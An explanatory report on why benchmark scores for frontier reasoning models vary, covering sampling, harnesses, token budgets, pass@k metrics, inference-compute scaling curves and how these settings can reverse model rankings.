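# How reliable are benchmark scores for frontier reasoning models?

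## What is behind a single benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading answers, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers report benchmark results when they release a model, and independent organisations publish their own. Most readers see only the headline score, which is a model's published average on a benchmark. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Its score depends partly on the model, but also on how much computation the evaluator allowed, which software ran the model, how many tasks there were, how many times the model attempted each one, and how the evaluator graded the answers. These conditions matter because a few percentage points often separate the top models on a leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*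 reports a 6-point gap in scores on a single coding benchmark between the best and worst equipped test machines.

### How a reasoning model answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly the size of a short word or part of one. Before answering, a reasoning model generates reasoning tokens, in which it may break the problem into parts, try an approach and abandon it for another. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API pay for the reasoning tokens but can't see them. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Researchers measure it in tokens, dollars or time.

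A model can answer the same question differently on two attempts, mainly because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different method and then a different answer.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated answers should be identical, but in practice they are not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of the remaining variation to the load on the server. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out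 as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting small differences can change which token is most probable. Some recent models don't let evaluators set the temperature to 0 at all. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default.

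A single attempt therefore gives only one of several possible outcomes. Under given settings, a model has a fixed solve rate on each task, meaning the share of repeated attempts that succeed. That rate may be 90% on one task and 50% on the next.

### From one task to a score

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is a convenient example because the research organisation that runs it, Epoch AI, publishes the whole procedure. The evaluator first chooses the set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 before releasing a second version in June 2026. Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, and Epoch's standard scores cover only the other 41. Practical problems can also limit the set, as when OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench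 Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, because it could not get the rest to run.

The evaluator also chooses the prompt. In its FrontierMath prompt, Epoch AI lists the tools and limits, explains the scoring, and advises the model to plan first and check its answer before submitting. These instructions are not part of the mathematical problem, and another evaluator could word them differently or leave them out. Epoch compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found four different prompt templates, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It then varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, Epoch could not distinguish this spread from chance.

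A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, manages its memory and collects its answer. On FrontierMath, the harness lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and submit its answer through a separate tool. The evaluator decides which tools to offer and whether every model gets the same ones. In mid-2026 Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, listed Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Anthropic's own harness and 80.4% in the benchmark's standard one, each with a margin of about two points. For an open model, the evaluator must also pick a company to host it, and hosts make mistakes. One host that Epoch AI tested did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

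That setting is the reasoning effort, which developers offer in steps such as low, medium, high and max. Anthropic's *Effort* guide describes effort as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget, and the amount of reasoning at a given label varies between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so an evaluator who doesn't change the setting compares the two models at different levels.

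A token budget is a hard limit on how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. Epoch allows 1,000,000 on a FrontierMath problem, counting what the model reads as well as what it writes, and requires the model to submit an answer in its next message once it has used 660,000. When a budget is too small, the attempt can end during the reasoning, before any visible answer, and the evaluator records a failure on a problem the model might have gone on to solve. A larger budget can thus raise the score of an unchanged model. Some benchmarks also limit time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task a limit of eight hours, set after trial runs showed how long the limit had to be to stop affecting the results.

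A model must give its answer in a prescribed form. On FrontierMath, this is a short Python function that returns a number or other mathematical object, and on a multiple-choice test it is a letter. The evaluator chooses how strictly to treat an answer in the wrong form. When Epoch AI gave no points for badly formatted answers on GPQA-Diamond, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

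A program, a model or a person then grades the answer, and many evaluators combine them. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on new mathematics competitions. They checked each final answer with both a program and a language model, and read the response themselves wherever the two disagreed, because even minor grading errors can have a large effect when a competition has 30 or 40 problems. Two human judges graded the proofs. On FrontierMath, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

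The last step, averaging, also involves decisions. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives a model three attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and averages them, then averages across tasks with equal weight. Attempts that crash, run out of time or end in a safety refusal score zero, although the firm first repeats an attempt up to ten times if the model's provider blocked it on safety grounds. Epoch, on its own results pages, normally clears technical errors before it reports a score. Neither policy is wrong, but a model on an unreliable server will score lower if crashes count as failures.

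### One attempt or several

Evaluators who make several attempts per task can combine them in different ways, and the choice changes the meaning of the score.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | expected share of tasks solved with one attempt each | a model that solves 15 of 30 problems in an average run has a pass@1 of 50% |
| pass@k | expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts | with a solve rate of 75% on a task, three attempts include a success 98% of the time |
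| pass^k | expected share of tasks solved in all of k attempts | with the same solve rate, all three attempts succeed 42% of the time |
| majority voting | the most frequent of several answers becomes the only one graded | from the answers 204, 117, 204, 96 and 204, the grader sees 204 |

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of solving it every time (pass^k) is pᵏ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a 75% solve rate, for which pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. For a whole benchmark, each metric is the average of its per-task values. Suppose a model always solves one of two tasks and solves the other half the time. Its pass@1 is 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or about 56%, rather than 42%.

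Pass@k suits tasks where the user can recognise a correct result, for instance because software tests confirm it. Pass^k suits tasks where any failure is serious, such as an agent dealing with customers. Majority voting doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it can make results worse. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the wrong one.

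The share of problems a model solves in one run can differ substantially from the share it solves in at least one of two runs, or in both. A run is one complete pass through the tasks with every setting fixed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison includes two 2025 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the first version of the benchmark. The model solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each run. Together the runs solved eight problems, a pass@2 of 17%, so only four problems (8%) were solved in both. One run used OpenAI's web application and the other used Epoch's harness, so they were not strict repetitions, but the overlap is calculated the same way.

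### How small the benchmarks are

Many well-known reasoning tests have few questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* benchmark, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, has two papers of 15 problems each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen from a pool of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA-Diamond's makers kept only questions that two experts had both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had got wrong.

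| Benchmark | Tasks | Value of one task, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, second version | 43 (41 private) | 2.3 (2.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.5 |

A three-point lead on a single year's AIME amounts to less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the top two places, with 96.3% at the second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at the highest, a gap of less than half a question. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of the 198 questions, so both must be averages over several attempts. At these scores a model misses only seven or eight questions, and the ranking of the top models depends on those few.

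Running each task several times lets a score change in smaller steps. With three attempts per task, one more success on Terminal-Bench adds half a point instead of one and a half. Vals AI, another testing firm, combined two years of AIME and ran each model eight times for this reason. But repeating the same problems doesn't show how the model would have done on a different set of 30 problems, which is a large part of the uncertainty in a score.

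The number of tasks in a benchmark can also change while its name stays the same, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number. Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks in version 2.1 and has 66 in version 4.1. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks because every current model its makers considered had solved them in all five attempts. Removing such tasks lowers the scores of all those models, though none of them has become worse. Evaluators must run the models again when the first digit of the version number changes, but need only regrade the old attempts when the second digit changes.

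### Comparing models and finding a model's best performance

People use benchmark scores both to compare models under equal conditions and to find out what a model can do at its best. A comparison needs the same tasks, harness and limits for every model, even if the harness suits none of them perfectly. A test of best performance needs whatever setup gets the most out of each model, usually the strongest available tools and a generous budget. Epoch AI recommends a simple standard harness for comparing models on coding tasks, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code for finding the limit of current ability. It adds that an evaluator who adapts the harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Similarly, Anthropic advises users of Claude Fable 5.2 to reserve the max setting for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where cost does not matter.

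A model can score much higher when it selects its best answer from many attempts than it would on a typical single attempt. For the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 attempts per problem and pick its own best through a knockout tournament. GPT-5 came first with 38% of the points. One of the human judges looked briefly at some of the unselected attempts and roughly estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection.

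Published tables do not always make clear which kind of result they contain. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* leaderboard shows only the best combination of model and harness for each model, while Artificial Analysis gives every combination of model, harness and effort setting its own row. Results for one model can also come from different sources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page warns that OpenAI's scores for its own models may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more inference compute or a different selection of problems (180 versus 290 in one case). If OpenAI reports a higher score for one model than Epoch does for another, any of these differences could account for the gap.

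## How much does a score rise when the model may use more compute?

A larger token budget can add more than ten points to a model's score on one benchmark and almost nothing on another. The gain depends on the tasks, the model, how large the usual budget already is, and how the model uses the extra tokens.

### Ways to spend compute

The simplest way for a model to use more compute is to reason for longer, for instance at a higher effort setting. A model with tools can also work for longer by running code, reading the result, fixing its mistakes and continuing, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so long attempts usually rely on compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its record with a summary. An evaluator may also allow repeated submission, where the model can give another answer after its first.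 Longer reasoning, longer work with tools and repeated submission all extend a single attempt, and researchers call this serial scaling. In parallel scaling, the model divides the tokens among several attempts that cannot build on one another.

More reasoning per turn doesn't always make an attempt more expensive. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, reports that a higher reasoning effort raised the median output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 90 to 122 tokens per turn, while the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.8 to $10.0. The cost also depends on how many turns the model takes and how much text it reads in each.

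### Capability curves

A capability curve is a plot of a model's score against the inference compute that the evaluator allowed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calculate the curve from finished attempts. Let sᵢ be the score that attempt i eventually earned, which on most benchmarks is 1 or 0, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The attempt earns credit only from that point on:

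Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the mean of these values over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three attempts succeed, after 0.5 million, 2 million and 8 million tokens, and two fail. The curve of success rate against token limit rises to 20% at 0.5 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 8 million. An evaluator who had set the limit at 1 million would have reported 20%.

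If the score is still rising at the token limit, some of the failed attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues judge whether the score is still rising by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit and converting the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count anything below one point as weak growth.

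A flat curve is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its ceiling, but a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or a harness that fails to retain earlier work can also flatten the curve. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on security tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from extra budget on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. However, its original run had a low spending limit, so there was little data from higher budgets to examine.

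Curves calculated from finished attempts may also be inaccurate because the model might have worked differently if it had been told that its budget was smaller. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, such a curve matches one from separate runs at each budget only if the model's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later. METR adds that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

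### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used five benchmarks and the same simple harness throughout. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro cover software work, FrontierMath covers mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many disciplines. HealthBench Hard consists of medical conversations, which a language model grades against criteria written by doctors. The researchers excluded the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with many submissions could work through the options.

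Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the harness confirmed only that it had saved each submitted answer. In the second, it also reported whether the answer was correct, and it ended the attempt after the first fully correct answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt stopped early if the model kept repeating itself. The token limits, from 5 million to 30 million per attempt, covered everything the model read and wrote.

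The study also draws on earlier AISI results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Ten models attempted 71 self-contained hacking challenges with up to 50 million tokens each. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens.

For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared the score at a typical published compute budget with the score at their own maximum. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

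| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Increase | Mean gain in points, ± spread across models | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
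| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's budget hardly grew, so its small gain doesn't show that it benefits little from compute. Its score was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Terminal-Bench limits time, not tokens, so the researchers estimated its typical budget from the number of tokens their models had used by the longest limit, 3.3 hours. Most of its tasks allow far less time, with a median of 15 minutes. Smaller budgets would have understated performance much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary published in July 2026, reports that results on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro improved by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, in contrast, extra tokens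 made almost no difference, and all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000.

The spread in gains across models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam is almost as large as the average gain. A spread that large would arise if some models gained almost nothing and others about 20 points, so adding 12 points to a published score is not a reliable correction. On FrontierMath, part of the spread reflects the models' age. As compute increased, the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

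The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain equals 1.4 problems and could easily differ on another set. These are the benchmark's public problems, so newer models may have seen them in training.

The size of the gain also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they did not. Much of this gain came from letting models answer again. Compared with the models' first submissions, further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On FrontierMath, further submissions added only about 6 points on average, nearly all within the first three answers. Such feedback is realistic where software tests or a proof checker can supply it, but a person who asks an expert-level question usually has no answer key.

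Even when the model gets no feedback, the study gives full credit if any submitted answer is correct. A curve calculated this way can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit when the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change.

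The hacking challenges showed some of the clearest gains from more compute, with all ten models still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. *Beyond Success Rate* also tested agents on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark in which they investigate an attack after the fact. Higher token use did not predict the best agent there, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak.

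Readers often can't tell how much compute a model used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit. Some newer benchmarks state both the budget and the number of attempts. For example, Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark of research problems gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

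### Long tasks and the apparent pace of progress

A fixed token budget tends to limit longer tasks more than shorter ones. In its July 2026 summary, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking challenges. Token use followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI gives rounder figures too: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These rise faster than the exponent implies, so they are only orders of magnitude. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity.

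If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts them off before shorter ones. One long task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects time horizons, which researchers often use to track progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimated this horizon for the models it tested on the hacking challenges, using several token budgets. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon at the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

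The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published two months earlier, notes that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and that only six take 8 hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is therefore longer than any task in the set and comes from extending a fitted curve. In that earlier work, AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because models without it succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, and because a constant limit made results comparable over time. Even with the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt.

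The token budget also affects how fast frontier models seem to improve. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the year before its July summary, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of six months to less than four. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do. For the same reason, the budget can change which of two models ranks higher.

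Researchers disagree about whether newer models gain more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast scores rose per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the budget at which a model began to solve tasks. Newer models had clearly higher rates on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but hardly higher rates on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2026 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found no consistent trend in the gain per token. It did find that scores eventually levelled off in every release period, but at higher token counts in later periods.

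A budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some models now keep improving when given more compute than they used on any single task in training. He expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

### Several attempts instead of one

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) is an early and unusually detailed study of parallel attempts. Epoch ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers and counted the problems it solved at least once.

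| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts required twice as many new attempts as the one before and raised the score by less. Epoch guessed that even unlimited repetition would leave GPT-5 below 50%. As a check, it gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and every attempt failed. This doesn't prove that the model could never solve them. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in a thousand attempts, so 132 failures in a row would be unsurprising.

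The same work shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of a token budget. GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch's old limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% under a limit ten times higher. But it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so the change in limit can directly explain at most three of the four percentage points. The rest is probably ordinary variation between runs.

In March 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise on Tier 4 with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Ten runs at the model's highest effort setting together solved 38% of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more compute on each answer, also scored 38%, but in a single run. The two results are not equivalent for a user, who may have to choose among up to ten different answers to a problem after ten runs.

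On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in one run, more than all 32 runs of GPT-5 combined had scored five months earlier.

All of these results predate the corrected version of FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the easier tiers and removed another five, in addition to its changes to Tier 4 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Some problems that GPT-5 never solved may have been faulty, in which case Epoch's estimate of the model's ceiling was too low.

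Thirty-two full runs also use 32 times as much compute as one, so a fairer test of parallel attempts keeps the total fixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used a whole budget with ten attempts that had a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and the share of good answers on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. Splitting helped much less where a model has to build on earlier steps, raising scores from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench, from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

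An attempt needs enough tokens to make progress on a problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts began to score higher than one long one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath this happened only at 9 to 10 million tokens, and not for the newest models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored lower there with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The best division can also lie in between. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, where any solution can still be improved. They rated the agents' best solutions at each budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten times as often as losing.

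For independent attempts, the researchers could calculate the expected gain exactly. If one group contains n attempts and another contains m of the same kind, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one is in the first group are n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore win at odds of 10 to 1, a gain of 400 Elo points, whatever the problem. Several agents improved faster than this at first because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, with all the problems pooled, every agent was improving more slowly than independent attempts would have. The strongest human contestants continued to improve for days on tasks from the same programming competitions.

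Once a session slows down in this way, it makes sense to start another. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a result 264 points better than a single long session and 355 points better than ten short ones.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Charts of capability curves usually show compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. Many curves look roughly straight on these charts over much of their length. In its first cybersecurity study, for example, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points.

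If the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then S = a + b log₁₀ C, where S is the score in percentage points, C is the compute, and b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. Raising S by one point requires multiplying C by 10^(1/b). If b is 10, a gain of one point takes about 26% more compute, ten points take ten times as much, and twenty points take a hundred times as much. The line must eventually flatten because the score can't exceed 100%.

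Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that charts plotting scores against compute on a logarithmic scale make progress look more impressive than it is. When researchers run a model many times and keep any correct answer, the results often follow a similar line, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model is using its tokens well. Forethought's main example is OpenAI's chart of o3's results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The strongest version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task and used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1, and the chart had no results for both models at the same budget. Forethought considers a steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, a better sign of progress than a curve that has only moved to the left, which means that the model reaches the same scores with less compute.

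Results on individual tasks help explain why the average score rises so smoothly. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that a model's successes on a given task tend to fall within a narrow range of token counts on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success on that task is close to zero below the range and climbs quickly within it. The range differs between tasks, so the average climbs gradually as the budget grows. With repeated independent attempts, successes are spread over a much wider range, because each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last.

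Costs that grow exponentially can still be affordable if they start low. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt at a hacking challenge cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. To find a sensible budget, Irregular proposed dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost per success is high when the budget is small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because many of the longest attempts went wrong early and never recover.

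A token bill can also rise because the tasks are larger, without the model becoming less efficient. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that graphs of growing time horizons leave out the cost of the work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that larger tasks cost more when people do them too. A programmer costs eight times as much for eight hours of work as for one, and nobody would call that a diminishing return. Redwood therefore suggests measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. If that share stays constant while the tasks get longer, the model is doing more work. If it rises, the improvement depends on spending that can't continue for long, because eventually the person becomes cheaper.

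Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. AISI's power law gives this view some support in software and cybersecurity. With an exponent of 1, the number of tokens a model needs per hour of human work stays constant as tasks get longer, and with a lower exponent it falls. However, AISI measured the fewest tokens that any model used to succeed at each task, and a typical attempt can use far more.

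## Can the choice of compute setting or harness change which model looks better?

Changing the compute setting or the harness can reverse a ranking. Extra compute helps some models more than others, so the leader at a small budget may trail at a large one. A harness can also help one model and hurt another. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, one model scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in another at the same effort setting.

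### When capability curves cross

Suppose model A scores 40% with 100,000 tokens per task and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in tokens. Model B scores 30% with 100,000 tokens but gains 15 points from each tenfold increase.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 million | 45% | 45% |
| 10 million | 50% | 60% |

An evaluator who allows 100,000 tokens will report that A leads by 10 points, and one who allows 10 million will report that B leads by 10. If both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic axis, S = a + b log₁₀ C, they cross where

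log₁₀ C = (a_A − a_B) / (b_B − b_A)

In the example, the curves cross after (40 − 30)/(15 − 5) = 1 tenfold increase in compute, from 100,000 tokens to a million. When the slopes are similar, the crossing point is very uncertain. If B gained 7 points per tenfold increase, the curves would not meet until 10 billion tokens, and a two-point error in either starting score would change that figure by a factor of ten. Many pairs of curves never cross at any practical budget, though the size of the lead can still change a great deal.

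*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at seven token limits per answer, from 64 to 4,096, and found that some models overtook others as the limit rose. The table shows some of the results on GPQA-Diamond and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Token limit | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
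| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The reversal on GSM8K is too large to be chance, but the one-point lead in the last row could easily be chance. Many of the differences arise because answers cut off by the token limit count as wrong. At 512 tokens, the smallest model led on GPQA-Diamond with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length, had not finished 59.7% of these questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS 20B led across all problems at the largest limit, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems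 that all four models had finished.

Scores under a tight token limit therefore partly measure how briefly a model answers. They are useful to someone who needs a fast reply, but they are weak evidence of how frontier models perform with budgets of a million tokens or more.

### Why effort labels don't match

Developers define their own effort levels, so "high" from one company may not involve as much reasoning as "high" from another. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at xhigh and OpenAI's at high, and described both as high reasoning effort. They also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call, which limits how much the amount of reasoning can differ between the two settings.

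Some published comparisons use differently labeled compute settings for different models. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort, well ahead of the 7.8% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored at max. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testers ran Opus 5 only at high effort because they had little time. Its score and cost at max could be higher or lower.

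Some scores come from settings that customers cannot choose. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI edited its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publication. One edit raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model.

### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses

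ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published an unusually complete set of results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The benchmark consists of games, also called environments, in which the model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. For each level the model completes, the testers divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model needed and square the result (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model won 60% of the games.

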